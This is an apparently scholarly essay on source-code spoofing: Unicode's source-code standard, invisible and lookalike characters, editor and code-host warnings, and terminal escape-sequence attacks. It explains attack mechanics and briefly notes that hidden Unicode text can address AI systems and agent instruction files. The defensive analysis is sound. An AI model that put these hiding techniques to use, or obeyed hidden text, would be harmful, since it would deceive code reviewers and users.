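*Avoiding Source Code Spoofing* (Davis, Leroy et al., 2022) proposed a working group on 20 January 2022, less than three months after the disclosure. One of the group's goals was more accurate wording in MITRE's two CVE entries, which blamed the Unicode specification. The direction controls had been in Unicode since its first version in 1991, and the Consortium had warned about their misuse for years. But few toolmakers had acted on the warnings, and Davis and colleagues concluded that compiler developers could not be expected to find this material and work out how it applied to them.

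*Source Code Handling* (Davis, 2023) reports that the group's first results appeared in September 2022. The group left the bidirectional algorithm unchanged. Annex #9, which defines the algorithm, gained a long example of rule HL4, which lets software divide a text into segments and order the segments itself. The group also clarified that the rules on spaces and punctuation in Annex #31, which covers names and syntax, apply to programming languages.

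Public review of the new standard closed on 4 July 2023, according to the Unicode Consortium's *Draft UTS #55, Unicode Source Code Handling* (2023). Davis announced the result in September 2023, and the group disbanded. The latest version of the standard is the second, from January 2024.

Developers may still come across Report #36, an older document on general Unicode security. The Unicode Consortium's *Stabilized Technical Report* warns that nobody has maintained the report since 2014 and that its advice may conflict with the newer standards. Standard #39, which defines skeletons for comparing lookalike names, is still maintained. Its latest version is from August 2026, and the Unicode Consortium's *Proposed Update UTS #39, Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026) lists only a clarified term and the removal of outdated text as changes.

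### Atoms in a fixed order

The standard divides a line of code into atoms. A name, an operator, a number and a run of spaces are each one atom. A string has at least three: the opening quotation mark, the contents and the closing quotation mark. Comment markers are also separate from the comment's contents.

Davis and colleagues give a line that subtracts 100 from a variable with a Hebrew name and stores the result in `s`. The line has eight atoms:

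| Atom | Place in storage | Place on screen as plain text | Place on screen under the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| `s` | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| space | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| `=` | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| space | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| אבג | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| `-` | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| `100` | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| `;` | 8 | 8 | 8 |

An editor that treats the line as prose displays 100 minus the variable. If the variable is 30, a reader expects 70, but the program calculates −70. An editor that follows the standard first splits the line into atoms and places them from left to right in their stored order, then applies the bidirectional algorithm to each atom separately. The Hebrew name still reads from right to left, but the minus sign and the number stay to the right of it.

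The standard calls this the basic ordering. Numbers always run from left to right, and a string's contents normally take the line's overall direction. A comment takes its direction from the first letter that has a fixed direction, because comments are usually prose. An editor may also offer to place all atoms from right to left, but the Unicode Consortium wants the user to choose this setting so that a file's contents cannot change it.

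Displaying every character from left to right in stored order would make Arabic and Hebrew unreadable, and it could also mislead readers. The Unicode Consortium gives an example of an Arabic string that would look like a badly drawn "welcome" but that the program would print as "forbidden father".

In the Trojan Source disclosure's administrator example, a control inside a comment made the comment's end marker appear before the test `if (isAdmin) {`. The standard's basic ordering confines a control's effect to its own atom, even if nothing closes the control. The end marker would appear at the end of the line, and a reviewer would see that the test was part of the comment.

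Controls can still rearrange the text inside an atom. The earlier "abc def" string would appear as "def abc", because the editor applies the bidirectional algorithm within the string. A reviewer could notice this only in an editor that also marks invisible characters.

Code inside a string can also be displayed misleadingly. For example, if the string contains JSON, a common data format, with Arabic text, the ordinary display order can make a value look like the name of an entry. An editor that recognizes the JSON should split it into atoms too. For search patterns and strings with placeholders, the editor has to keep the literal text in readable order while isolating the syntax within it. This requires analyzing the grammar, whereas the basic ordering only requires dividing the code into atoms.

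A website that displays code can implement the basic ordering with little extra work. Syntax highlighting, which colours names, strings and comments differently, usually already puts each piece in its own HTML element, so the site only has to set the text direction of each element.

### Misleading code without direction controls

The Unicode Consortium prefers this approach to a ban on direction controls partly because code can mislead without them. In one of its examples, a line of Ada with no invisible characters appears to loop through the Hebrew alphabet from alef, the first letter, to tav, the last. The stored range goes from tav to alef, which makes it empty, so the loop never runs. The quotation marks, spaces and dots between the two letters are neutral characters, so the bidirectional algorithm treats everything from tav to alef as one right-to-left run and swaps the ends of the range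 on screen.

Another example uses right-to-left marks, which are not among the nine controls in the Trojan Source paper. A line of Rust appears to return `x >> 8`, which shifts x's binary digits eight places to the right, but the stored operator is `<<`, a left shift, with a right-to-left mark on each side. The marks make the operator part of a right-to-left run, so the display mirrors it. If x is 512, a reader expects 2, but the program returns 131,072. Rustc's error for the nine controls would not stop this, because Rust allows direction marks wherever it allows a space.

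Davis and colleagues describe a more harmful case in C++. A call appears to print one long string, but the string ends early and the program prints the contents of a variable called `password`. The deception needs only two Hebrew letters and an unmatched bracket between them.

Line breaks can mislead even when all the text is in English. In this example from the standard, a C function seems to check its argument before doing anything else:

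```c
// Check preconditions.
if (arg == (void*)0) return -1;
```

Suppose a single-line comment ends with U+2028, the line separator, instead of an ordinary line break, and the next line contains a check. Editors that follow Unicode's rules show the check on its own line. C11, the 2011 version of C, does not recognize U+2028 as a line break, so the compiler treats both lines as one comment and ignores the check. Syntax colouring is unlikely to reveal the problem, because the editor usually colours the code according to its own line breaks.

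In Ada 2005, code that appears to be part of a comment can execute, because the language treats U+0085 as the end of a line and some editors do not. In Unicode's example, such an editor shows `return null;` as the continuation of a comment that begins "Here we must not yet". The compiler ends the comment after "yet", so the return executes.

The Unicode Consortium wants languages and editors to recognize the same set of line breaks. A language can instead forbid the ones it does not recognize, as long as it also forbids them in comments. Rust recognizes only the line feed, so a Rust project should check for the others separately.

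A comment can also contain characters that look like its end marker, such as a mathematical asterisk followed by a slash, so that a reader mistakes the rest of the comment for code. The Unicode Consortium recommends a warning whenever a comment's displayed contents include something that looks like the end marker. It advises against a similar warning for strings, because many legitimate strings contain curly quotation marks that resemble the straight ones around them.

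### Conversion to plain text

Developers often read code outside an editor, for example in an email or in a compiler's error message. The programs that display this text do not know the grammar of the language, so they cannot find the atoms. For these cases the standard defines a conversion that changes the invisible characters in the file so that ordinary text software displays the atoms in the correct order:

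1. Split each line into atoms and delete any left-to-right and right-to-left marks from the spaces between them.
2. After an atom that may end in right-to-left text, insert a left-to-right mark at the first place where it does not change the program.
3. If a comment may start with right-to-left text, put a first strong isolate at its start.
4. Close any controls that are still open in a comment, unless the comment runs to the end of the line.
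5. Report an error if a string leaves a control open or if the language allows no mark where one is necessary.

In the subtraction above, the converter would put a left-to-right mark between the Hebrew name and the minus sign. The mark acts like an invisible Latin letter, so the minus sign and 100 stay on the right. In the Rust example, step 1 would delete the marks around the operator, and `<<` would appear as stored. In the Ada loop, new marks would show that the range starts with tav.

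The converter inserts more marks than it needs. A line that assigns X to a Hebrew variable displays correctly without a mark, because X is a Latin letter. But if a programmer later changed X to 1 + X in a plain text editor, the 1 would appear on the other side of the variable. Inserting a mark in advance prevents this.

The conversion is idempotent, so a project can enforce it by running the converter on every proposed change and rejecting any file the converter alters.

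The conversion works only if the language allows direction marks between atoms, as Ada 2012 and Rust do. It does not fix JSON or search patterns inside strings, or strings with unmatched brackets like the one in the `password` example. The Unicode Consortium suggests that converters test for such brackets separately and report an error.

### Whether to ban direction controls

Boucher and Anderson want compilers to reject or warn about direction controls that a comment or string leaves open. The Unicode Consortium holds that tools should not prohibit direction controls, because bidirectional text sometimes needs them to display correctly. Its own experts were at first more in favour of restrictions. In 2022 Davis and colleagues suggested that a lint could require programmers to write the controls as visible codes, which would deal with "a large swath" of ordering problems. Their list of candidate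 characters for this treatment also included the invisible Hangul fillers, so the lint would have caught Ettlinger's invisible variable name, but it left out variation selectors and so would have missed GlassWorm.

| Measure | What it stops | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on all nine controls, as in rustc | Controls that rearrange code or the contents of strings | The Ada loop, the Rust shift and the line separator | Some right-to-left comments become hard to read, and strings need visible codes. |
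| Ban on unterminated controls, as Boucher and Anderson propose | Controls in comments and strings that rearrange the code outside them | The same examples, and closed controls inside a string | The ban rejects some harmless comments. |
| Basic ordering in the editor | All reordering of atoms, with or without controls | Reordering inside a string, and anyone who uses other software to read the code | Every editor and review site must be able to split every language into atoms. |
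| Conversion to plain text | Most reordering of atoms in any software | Code inside strings, and unmatched brackets | The language must allow marks, and files gain invisible characters. |

Using visible codes in place of the controls can make text appear in a different order in the source than in the output, a drawback that Rust's error message does not mention. The Unicode Consortium gives the example of a string with Arabic text and two company names. In the editor, the string reads as if Google is a subsidiary of YouTube, but the program displays that YouTube is a subsidiary of Google. The codes affect the order only in the output, whereas the real controls also affect it in the editor.

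The proposed ban on unterminated controls also conflicts with the standard's converter. When a Hebrew comment runs to the end of a line, the converter opens an isolate at the start of the comment and leaves it unclosed. The isolate's effect ends with the line anyway, and a closing character there could disrupt the display if someone later added text after it. The comment is harmless, but it would violate the ban, and rustc would refuse to compile the file by default.

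A better test is whether a control affects anything outside its own atom, and the Unicode Consortium suggests a warning when one does. A compiler could apply this test with little extra work because it has already split the file into names, strings and comments. The warning would protect people whose editors display code as prose. The Ada loop would still need the basic ordering, because its line contains no controls to detect.

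### Marks for invisible characters

The Unicode Consortium recommends that editors offer an option to show normally invisible characters. Showing them can disrupt how the surrounding text displays. A visible symbol in the middle of a Persian word could separate letters that should join, and an editor that displayed a direction control as a symbol but ignored its effect would put the words in the wrong order.

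| Character | Suggested display |
|---|---|
| Zero-width non-joiner | A vertical bar drawn over the text |
| Zero-width joiner | A vertical bar with an x on top |
| Variation selector | An outline around the character it modifies |
| Left-to-right or right-to-left mark | A small bent arrow |
| Embedding, override or isolate | Its abbreviation, such as RLE |

Editors should preferably show no symbol where a joiner or selector has its normal effect, which reduces clutter for people who write in Persian or Sinhala. Embeddings, overrides and isolates get more prominent abbreviations because they are rarer and one mistake can rearrange the rest of a line.

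The outline for variation selectors would be a weak warning of GlassWorm. Unicode's rules for dividing text into characters attach every selector in an unbroken run to the visible character before it. All the hidden characters in a GlassWorm string could therefore appear as a single outline around a quotation mark. A reviewer might notice the outline but could not tell from it that the string held a whole program.

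### Mixed scripts in parts of a name

The standard's skeleton comparison finds lookalike names only when both names are available. Another check can find some mistakes in a single name by splitting it into parts and looking for a suspicious mixture of scripts within a part. It splits the name at underscores, between a lowercase letter and an uppercase one, and before an uppercase letter followed by a lowercase one.

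This check would help the Russian programmer who left a Latin O in `HTTPОтвет`, her name for an HTTP response:

| Name | Parts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `HTTPЗапрос` | `HTTP` and `Запрос` | No warning, because each part uses one script |
| `HTTPOтвет`, with a Latin O | `HTTP` and `Oтвет` | A warning, because the second part mixes scripts and looks like a wholly Cyrillic word |
| `Δt` | `Δt` | No warning, because neither letter looks like one from the other script |
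| `іѕѕрасе`, all in Cyrillic | `іѕѕрасе` | No warning, because the name uses one script |

More exactly, a part triggers a warning if it mixes scripts beyond a set limit and has a lookalike written entirely in one of those scripts. The second condition exempts `Δt`, a normal way to write a change in time. An editor can run the check as soon as the programmer types the name. As the last row shows, an attacker can evade the check by writing the whole name in one script, so a project still needs the skeleton comparison.

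The limit comes from the restriction levels in Standard #39. Hadley and Pournader define six, from strictest to loosest:

| Level | What a name may contain | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. ASCII-only | ASCII characters | `paypal` |
| 2. Single script | Characters that all belong to one script or writing system | `Ответ` |
| 3. Highly restrictive | Also Latin letters mixed with Japanese, Chinese or Korean | `HTTPサーバー` |
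| 4. Moderately restrictive | Also Latin letters mixed with one other everyday script, except Cyrillic and Greek | `HTTPसर्वर` |
| 5. Minimally restrictive | Any mixture of scripts | `HTTPЗапрос` |
| 6. Unrestricted | Also characters outside the security profile | `µ`, the micro sign |

The source code check applies its second condition to any part of a name above level 3. Urban's proposal for C++ instead applied a rule close to level 4 to whole names, so it would have rejected `HTTPЗапрос`. A name at a low level can still be a lookalike. For example, "scope" written in Cyrillic letters passes at level 2.

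The security profile is the list of characters that Standard #39 recommends for names where security matters. It leaves out obsolete letters, technical symbols and invisible characters, among others. A language rarely adopts the list unchanged. If *C* is the set of characters that the language allows in names, *A* the set on the list and *E* the language's own exceptions, such as the dollar sign, then the permitted set is

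*C′* = (*C* ∩ *A*) ∪ *E*.

The profile has excluded the zero-width joiner and non-joiner since Unicode 15.0. The Unicode Consortium allows them again for source code because some languages need them. The Persian word for "update", for example, contains a non-joiner, and without it the letters spell the name Behrooz. To prevent abuse, the standard applies rules from Standard #39 that permit the two characters only in certain contexts, such as where a non-joiner separates letters that would otherwise join. A non-joiner in the English word `Version` would trigger a warning. A Persian programmer whose keyboard has a key for the character could type one there by accident.

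The Unicode Consortium's list of extra mathematical symbols for use in names reflects their use in C++, Swift and Julia programs on GitHub. The security profile excludes these symbols, and the Consortium expects security-sensitive projects to disallow them.

### Adoption

Most of what is known about adoption comes from the Unicode Consortium itself, as of January 2024:

| Software | What it implements | Difference or limit |
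|---|---|---|
| Visual Studio | Basic ordering | Comments always run from left to right. |
| Visual Studio Code, from version 1.66 | Basic ordering, and outlines for variation selectors | Comments always run from left to right. |
| Notepad | The suggested symbols for joiners and direction marks | The Consortium does not list it as using the basic ordering. |
| Rustc | Warnings about lookalike names and characters outside the security profile | The comparison of names ignores bidirectional reordering. |

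The two Microsoft editors display comments in a way that stops them from rearranging code but can make them hard to read. Davis and colleagues give the example of a Hebrew comment that mentions "UAX9" and "HL4". Displayed from left to right, its phrases appear in the wrong order, so it reads roughly ".HL4 section ,UAX9 display the text according to". Visual Studio already put tokens in a fixed order when Davis and colleagues wrote their proposal in January 2022, so the standard partly describes an existing method.

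By then, a few tools had adopted similar checks for names. An OCaml package warned about names that mixed scripts without an underscore between them. The Swift and Rust compilers used lookalike data to give clearer error messages, such as when a programmer typed curly quotation marks instead of straight ones. Davis announced that ICU, Unicode's widely used software library, would include the bidirectional skeleton from October 2023, so tool developers would no longer have to write it themselves.

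Software can conform to Unicode without conforming to Technical Standard #55, and developers who adopt the standard's basic ordering don't have to adopt its conversion to plain text or its checks on names. Placing atoms right to left and displaying symbols for invisible characters are only recommendations. A code review site that displays every line as ordinary prose, and so shows the Ada loop running from alef to tav, still conforms to Unicode.

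## How editors and code-hosting sites show suspicious characters

GitHub, Bitbucket and GitLab responded to Trojan Source by adding warnings, which a site can do without knowing the grammar of any programming language. A warning is one of five ways a tool can handle a suspicious character. These ways differ in what the reader learns and in how much they harm ordinary text.

### Five ways to treat a suspicious character

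To determine whether a zero-width non-joiner is suspicious, a tool has to check the surrounding text. The Persian word for "update" needs one, but attackers also put one inside the name `.git` to get past Git's check.

| What the tool does | What the reader learns | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Renders the character normally | Nothing | Persian looks right, but so does the false `.git`. |
| Highlights its position | Something unusual is here | If ordinary text sets off many highlights, people ignore them or turn them off. |
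| Replaces it on screen with its code point, such as `<200c>` | Which character it is, where it is and how many there are | Words and emoji break up, and a direction control shown this way may no longer order the text as its author intended. |
| Removes it | Nothing, unless the tool reports the removal | The Persian word turns into the name Behrooz. |
| Rejects the file | The file breaks a rule | Legitimate files fail until someone rewrites them or adds an exception. |

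Removal is the riskiest choice because it changes the text silently. UnicodeFYI's *Invisible Character* offers a Python function that deletes every character in Unicode's "format" category. The function would damage Persian words and emoji but leave a GlassWorm string intact, because GlassWorm uses variation selectors, which are not in that category. A tool that removes characters only from the screen makes names that differ only in those characters look the same.

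A tool can also mix these methods. *invisibles.rs*, a source file of the code editor Zed, contains rules for highlighting invisible characters and replacing most of them with a blank space. The zero-width joiner is highlighted but not replaced, which keeps combined emoji intact. The zero-width non-joiner is not exempt, so by these rules a Persian word correctly spelled with one would have a gap in the middle. The 6,492 selectors in the GlassWorm sample that Endor Labs examined would each become a blank space, so the string containing them would not look empty.

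### Banners and highlights on code-hosting sites

GitHub's *Warning about bidirectional Unicode text* (31 October 2021) announced that the site had begun to display a warning on any file that contains bidirectional control characters. The notice is dated the day before the Trojan Source paper came out. GitHub advises readers to open the file in an editor that shows the characters, such as Visual Studio Code, and check that they are necessary. People who use the characters intentionally and correctly can ignore the warning.

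The second warning, of 1 May 2025, covers "hidden Unicode text". GitHub does not list the characters that trigger it. The announcement mentions the danger that AI systems will interpret such text differently from people and refers to an article about text hidden in tag characters, so the warning presumably covers those characters. It did not flag the variation selectors used by GlassWorm.

Atlassian highlights direction controls in Bitbucket, its code-hosting site, and in Jira and Confluence. When the reader points at one, a message explains that these characters change the order of the text and could obscure malicious code. This is more useful than a banner for the whole file because the reader doesn't have to search for the character or open another program. *Bidirectional warning in code blocks*, a help page for Atlassian's Trello service, also notes that these characters have legitimate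 uses in languages such as Arabic and Urdu.

Code reviewers mostly read diffs, which show only the changed lines of a file. Both GitHub announcements describe warnings on a file's contents and do not mention diffs. Gerbet (2021), in *Add warnings when displaying code with bidirectional Unicode text*, planned the same warnings for Tuleap, another development platform, in both the diffs of proposed changes and the ordinary file view.

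Neither GitHub warning was designed for lookalike letters, which are visible. Altfield, a developer who wrote an automatic check for proposed changes on GitHub, points out this gap in the 2021 warning. His check posts a comment on the proposed change. He suggests that the check should also fail, to make it clearer to the reviewer that the code should not be merged.

### Visual Studio Code's false alarms

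It took three attempts to make the highlighting of suspicious characters tolerable in Visual Studio Code, the editor that GitHub recommends. The first version, in *November 2021 (version 1.63)* (2021), marked uncommon invisible characters and characters that look like ASCII ones. Both checks were on by default, except in Markdown documents. In Restricted Mode, which the editor uses for folders the user has not declared trustworthy, it marked every character outside ASCII. This is a safe way to inspect a stranger's English-language project, but it would also mark every Chinese character in a comment.

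Visual Studio Code's *January 2022 (version 1.64)* (2022) added two settings to reduce false positives. One lists languages whose common characters the editor should accept, which by default are the languages of the editor and the operating system. The other lets the user turn off highlighting inside strings. This keeps the editor from flagging translated messages, but also from flagging the code that GlassWorm keeps in strings.

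A month later, Visual Studio Code's *February 2022 (version 1.65)* (2022) stopped marking a character if its word consists of non-ASCII characters and at least one of them could not be mistaken for ASCII. In `журнал`, Russian for "log", the letters у, р and а resemble Latin ones, but ж does not, so the editor leaves the whole word unmarked. Every letter of the Cyrillic `роре` resembles a Latin letter, so the editor still marks that name.

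The rule also applies to invisible characters, so the editor no longer flags a non-joiner in a Persian word. This improves on the editor's *vscode gremlins* add-on, which draws a red bar wherever a non-joiner occurs.

Both refinements miss some deceptive text. On a computer set to Russian, Cyrillic letters are common characters of an accepted language, so the false `роре` would probably go unmarked too. Two reviewers with the same editor could then see different warnings for the same line. Adding a non-joiner to a Persian variable name after a letter that never joins the next one creates a second name that looks identical, and the context rule would leave it unmarked. Comparing the skeletons of the two names would reveal the pair. According to Visual Studio Code's release notes, the feature cannot detect every attack.

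Other tools made similar corrections. In August 2022, the developers of Gitea, a program for running a code-hosting site, rewrote its detection to resemble Visual Studio Code's. The new version is less strict about combining marks, such as accents stored separately from their letters and many of the vowel signs in Hindi and Thai, according to the change description in *ambiguous_gen_test.go* (2022) from Forgejo, a program that developed out of Gitea. Zed's developers left the wide space used in Chinese text unmarked because it already looks wide. They also exempted the two variation selectors that choose between a symbol's plain and emoji forms, so a red heart doesn't trigger a highlight.

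Joiners in Indic scripts need the same care as those in emoji. For example, the usual Sinhala spelling of "Sri" in "Sri Lanka" contains a zero-width joiner, and without it the letters separate. Zed keeps the joiner in the text, so the letters stay joined, but a tool that replaced it with `<200d>` would separate them.

False alarms also affect people who write in English. Code in Lean, a language for mathematical proofs, is full of mathematical symbols. In *VScode highlighting non-ascii characters*, Chou (2025) asked other Lean users how to remove the highlighting from non-ASCII characters in his editor. Another user thought the cause was a known fault that appears only when Visual Studio Code opens for the first time. Chou had already found instructions for turning the highlighting off.

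### Whether Visual Studio Code shows GlassWorm

Evidence conflicts on whether Visual Studio Code reveals invisible characters. Forgejo (2022) copies its list of invisible characters from Visual Studio Code's data, and the list contains all 256 variation selectors and the tag characters. The Unicode Consortium also says the editor outlines variation selectors. But when Endor Labs opened a GlassWorm file in Visual Studio Code next to a hex editor, the hidden code was invisible in Visual Studio Code. Makari had the same experience.

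Both accounts could be true if the editor draws one thin, easily overlooked outline around the whole run of selectors. The researchers may also have used different settings. A team that relies on the editor should test its own configuration with a harmless string of selectors.

### Vim's code points

Vim, a terminal text editor, displays direction controls and some other invisible characters as code points in angle brackets, but it does not display variation selectors. Iñiguez Goia (2026), in *vim does not display unicode variation selectors*, tried nine settings without making them appear. Only switching Vim to an old Western European encoding worked, because Vim then displayed each byte as a separate character.

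In *Add mitigations for attacks that use unicode steganography*, Rezende (March 2026) asked that Vim warn users whenever such characters enter the editor, including by pasting, and display a code point in place of each one. A contributor explained that Vim draws nothing because its code classifies the selectors as zero-width combining characters, which disappear before the display software handles them. If Vim treated them as unprintable, the string in the Endor Labs sample would expand to more than 45,000 visible characters, because each selector would appear as a seven-character code such as `<e0154>`.

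The objections in both discussions concerned the default. One maintainer asked whether variation selectors weren't meant to be invisible, and noted that the file viewers `more` and `less` hide them too. Another participant, Peter Kenny, saw no clear limit on which characters to reveal, since an en space is also invisible and looks like an ordinary space. He preferred an optional add-on, or a change only for JavaScript and TypeScript files. In April the discussion was leaning towards an option.

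An option helps only people who already suspect something. Showing code points only for runs of two or more selectors would avoid most of the conflict. Emacs takes a similar approach to direction controls. Its command `highlight-confusing-reorderings` looks for text whose display order is suspicious, so harmless controls need not trigger a warning.

### What each tool marks

The table combines announcements, source code and tests from 2021 to 2026. A dash means that these leave the point open.

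| Tool | Direction controls | Lookalikes | Zero-width characters | Variation selectors | Tag characters | In diffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | Yes | Not in May 2025 | Probably, since May 2025 | Not in October 2025 | Probably, since May 2025 | Announcements mention only files |
| Bitbucket | Yes | – | – | – | – | – |
| GitLab | Yes | – | – | – | – | – |
| Gitea and Forgejo | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes for lookalikes |
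| Visual Studio Code | Yes | Yes | Yes | Conflicting reports | On its list | – |
| Vim | Yes, on macOS and Ubuntu | – | Some, such as U+FEFF | Not in April 2026 | – | – |
| Zed | Yes | – | Yes | Yes, except the two for emoji and plain symbols | A comment in the code says no, but the code includes them | – |

Editors and code-hosting sites flag direction controls most consistently, as expected after the publicity these characters received in 2021. They flag the characters GlassWorm used much less consistently, and a project that uses several tools can't assume that a warning in one will appear in another.

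### What reviewers notice

A lookalike character can easily pass code review, as the maintainers of curl, the download tool, learned when a contributor tested them without warning. curl's *detecting malicious unicode* (2025) recounts that James Fuller submitted a large cleanup of some scripts and replaced one ASCII letter in a web address with a lookalike. Neither the reviewers nor the project's automatic checks detected it. Fuller revealed the change later in a presentation.

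When an Armenian letter replaced a Latin g in an address, GitHub's diff view marked the text as changed, but the old and new versions looked the same. An attacker would pair the swap with a real correction to the same address, giving the reviewer an innocent explanation for the mark. Gitea displayed a warning about the replacement. GitHub had introduced a warning about hidden text two weeks earlier, but it didn't help because the Armenian letter is visible. On the day the post appeared, GitHub told curl that it was working on a fix.

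This is a single incident with no comparison group, and the curl project does not say how many people reviewed the change, so we can't infer from it how often reviewers miss such letters or whether they would have acted on a warning. A controlled experiment could give half the reviewers a warning and compare the results, but none of the toolmakers discussed here cites one in support of its design. Boucher and Anderson also based their doubts about reviewers on judgement rather than measurement.

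People might learn to ignore a crude warning. If it had the same 98.8% false-positive rate as Boucher and Anderson's GitHub scan, a reviewer would see about 82 false alarms for each match worth a closer look.

The curl project now checks every file automatically instead of depending on reviewers. The check fails if it finds a non-ASCII character outside a short list of permitted characters and files. To make this practical, the developers replaced non-ASCII characters in the test files with visible codes, and found that some of the characters had got there by mistake. The check would have caught Fuller's letter, and would also catch GlassWorm and Trojan Source. The rule is easy for curl to follow because most of the project was already plain ASCII. A project with Hindi comments would need so many exceptions that the rule would provide little protection.

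### A choice for each part of a project

A project can safely reject most invisible characters in the names of variables and functions. Direction controls, tags and Hangul fillers have no good use there, and the project should allow joiners only where Unicode's standards permit them. To catch lookalike letters, tools should compare names and warn about those that look the same, rather than highlight every ambiguous letter.

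Strings should look normal on screen, since their purpose is often to show text to users. An editor should highlight direction controls in strings, and the project should reject runs of variation selectors. *Make sequences with multiple variation selectors in a row formally non-conformant* (Freytag, Davis and Scherer, 2026) proposes that Unicode 18.0 make such runs a violation of the standard, which would give the project's rule official support. A single misplaced selector may be an accident, so the editor should only highlight it. In *Unicode variation selectors creating invisible characters*, a Sublime Text user describes one way this happens. Deleting a pasted heart takes two presses of backspace, and someone who removes only the visible part leaves the selector behind.

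Editors and code-hosting sites should leave ordinary text in comments unmarked, whatever its language. They should highlight and name the dangerous characters, which are those that affect code outside the comment or imitate its end marker. Banning direction controls in comments is stricter than necessary, although Yarbrough, who wrote the CERT/CC notice on Trojan Source, calls a ban on them in languages and compilers the simplest defence.

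File names are short, and people often decide from the name alone whether to open a file, so replacing direction controls with code points is worth doing even though it looks ugly. The screensaver disguised as a Word document would then appear with `<202e>xcod.scr` at the end of its name, making the real extension visible. Joiners should stay as they are, except in names that a program treats specially, such as `.git`, where the server should reject them.

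Configuration files and build scripts mostly contain text for machines, so curl's method of rejecting all non-ASCII characters, with listed exceptions such as files of translated messages, suits them best. Web addresses in source code should also be limited to ASCII, with non-ASCII domain names written in their ASCII form. Visual Studio Code doesn't highlight suspicious characters in Markdown by default, so developers should decide whether to turn highlighting on. If a project keeps instructions for a coding agent in Markdown files, its developers should turn it on and also scan those files for invisible characters.

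## Escape sequences that change what a terminal shows

Developers also read code, logs and error messages in a terminal. A program sends the terminal a single stream of characters. Most are text to display, but some are instructions to move the cursor, erase a line or change the window's title. The stream doesn't record who wrote each part, so if a program prints text from an untrusted source unchanged, the terminal will also carry out any instructions in that text.

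### Text and orders in one stream

The orders come from hardware terminals such as DEC's VT100, which modern terminal programs imitate. The simplest are single control characters. A carriage return, U+000D, moves the cursor to the start of the line, and a backspace, U+0008, moves it one place to the left. Neither erases anything, so new text replaces old text only where it covers it. Suppose a file contains the word "northern", a carriage return and the word "south":

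| View | Result |
|---|---|
| Bytes in the file | 6E 6F 72 74 68 65 72 6E 0D 73 6F 75 74 68 |
| Terminal | `southern` |
| Escaped view, from the command `cat -v` | `northern^Msouth` |

The terminal draws "northern", returns to the start of the line when it reaches the carriage return, and draws "south" over the first five letters, so the line reads "southern". The escaped view instead shows each control character as a caret followed by the character whose code is 64 higher. A carriage return has code 13 and M has code 77, so the carriage return appears as `^M`.

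Longer commands start with the ESC character, U+001B, which appears as `^[` in the escaped view. If ESC, `[` and `K` followed "south" in the file, the terminal would also erase the leftover "ern" and show only "south".

| Sequence | What the terminal does | How an attacker can use it |
|---|---|---|
| ESC `[G` | Moves the cursor to the first column | To write over a label at the start of the line |
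| ESC `[K` | Erases the rest of the line | To remove a warning |
| ESC `[31m` | Makes the following text red | To imitate an error message |
| ESC `[8m` | Conceals the following text, in terminals that support this | To hide a command |
| ESC `]2;` and a text | Sets the window's title | To store text that the terminal may later send back |
| ESC `]8;` and an address | Turns the following text into a link | To show one address and open another |
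| ESC `]52;` and data | Changes the clipboard, in some terminals | To replace what the user pastes next |

Backspaces are enough to disguise a shell script. The attacker writes a harmful command, a hash sign to start a comment, a series of backspaces, and a harmless command. The terminal draws the harmless command over the harmful one and the hash sign. The shell runs the harmful command and ignores everything after the hash sign. As with Trojan Source, the reader sees a valid line that the computer does not run.

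A terminal can also send text back as if the user had typed it. Programs sometimes query the terminal for the cursor's position or the background colour, and the terminal sends its reply through the same channel as keystrokes. A text editor that sends a query waits to read the reply. But if the query is hidden in a file that someone displays with `cat`, no program is waiting for the reply, so it arrives at the shell's prompt. An attacker who controls the reply can therefore type a command on someone else's computer.

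### Moore's tests in 2003

H D Moore examined both dangers in Digital Defense's *Terminal Emulator Security Issues* (2003). He wrote that the idea was more than ten years old and that he wanted to find out which current terminals were still vulnerable. He listed the versions of nine he tested.

The most widespread weakness was title reporting, in which a terminal sends its window title to the program that asks for it. An attack has these steps:

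1. The attacker's text sets the title to a command.
2. The text asks the terminal to report its title.
3. The terminal sends the title to the shell, which treats it as typing.
4. The text conceals the command and displays a message such as "press Enter to continue".
5. The user presses Enter, and the shell runs the command.

The fifth step was necessary because most terminals did not allow a carriage return in a title. Moore confirmed the weakness in xterm, dtterm, uxterm, rxvt, Eterm, hanterm and PuTTY, but found no way to hide the command in PuTTY. Konsole, SecureCRT and GNOME Terminal 2.0 were safe. His study lists aterm as both vulnerable and safe.

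Eterm and rxvt had a worse fault that needed no keypress. Both supported an escape sequence that saved the window's contents to a file. An attacker could clear the screen, print any text and save it under any name, for example as the list of keys that the computer accepts for login. Rxvt did not overwrite existing files, but Eterm deleted the old file first. The terminal wrote the file to the computer it ran on, even if the user was reading text from a remote server.

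To reach a victim, an attacker needed only a program that printed or recorded outside text. The Apache web server cleaned its access log but allowed ESC characters in its error log, so an attacker could target an administrator watching that log by requesting a page with an escape sequence in its name. Download tools such as wget and curl could also pass a hostile server's reply to the terminal.

The study led to sixteen CVE entries, fifteen for terminals and one for Apache. Eterm's developers had already turned off the file-saving sequence in October 2002, but many Linux distributions still shipped the older version. Moore thought terminals should turn off such features by default, because users can't be sure that every command-line tool removes escape sequences.

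### The argument on oss-security in 2015

Twelve years later, the question of who should filter escape sequences came up on oss-security, a mailing list about open-source security. Seifried (2015), who worked on product security at Red Hat, asked in *Terminal escape sequences* whether these attacks were "the new XSS for admins". XSS, or cross-site scripting, is an attack in which a website passes a stranger's code to its visitors' browsers. Seifried was concerned about programs that print their logs directly to the terminal. He advised against using very old terminals, since most or all of Red Hat's own seemed safe.

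Steve Grubb, also of Red Hat, had looked at the code of VTE, a component that many Linux terminals share. VTE always returns "Terminal" when a program requests the window title because, according to a comment in the code, reporting the real title would create a vulnerability. Grubb concluded that most major terminals were safe. Chazelas replied that developers had fixed these flaws decades ago but that people writing newer terminals could forget about them. His example was Terminology, which reported its title and also let displayed text trigger file reads and web requests.

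In a later message, Grubb quotes Andy Lutomirski asking why a terminal should ever type anything in response to text it displays, even a fixed word. Fixed answers can also be dangerous. One old sequence makes some terminals identify themselves with an answer that contains a slash. A shell treats a word containing a slash as the path to a program, so an attacker who can put a program at that path, for instance through an archive that the victim unpacks, may get the shell to run it.

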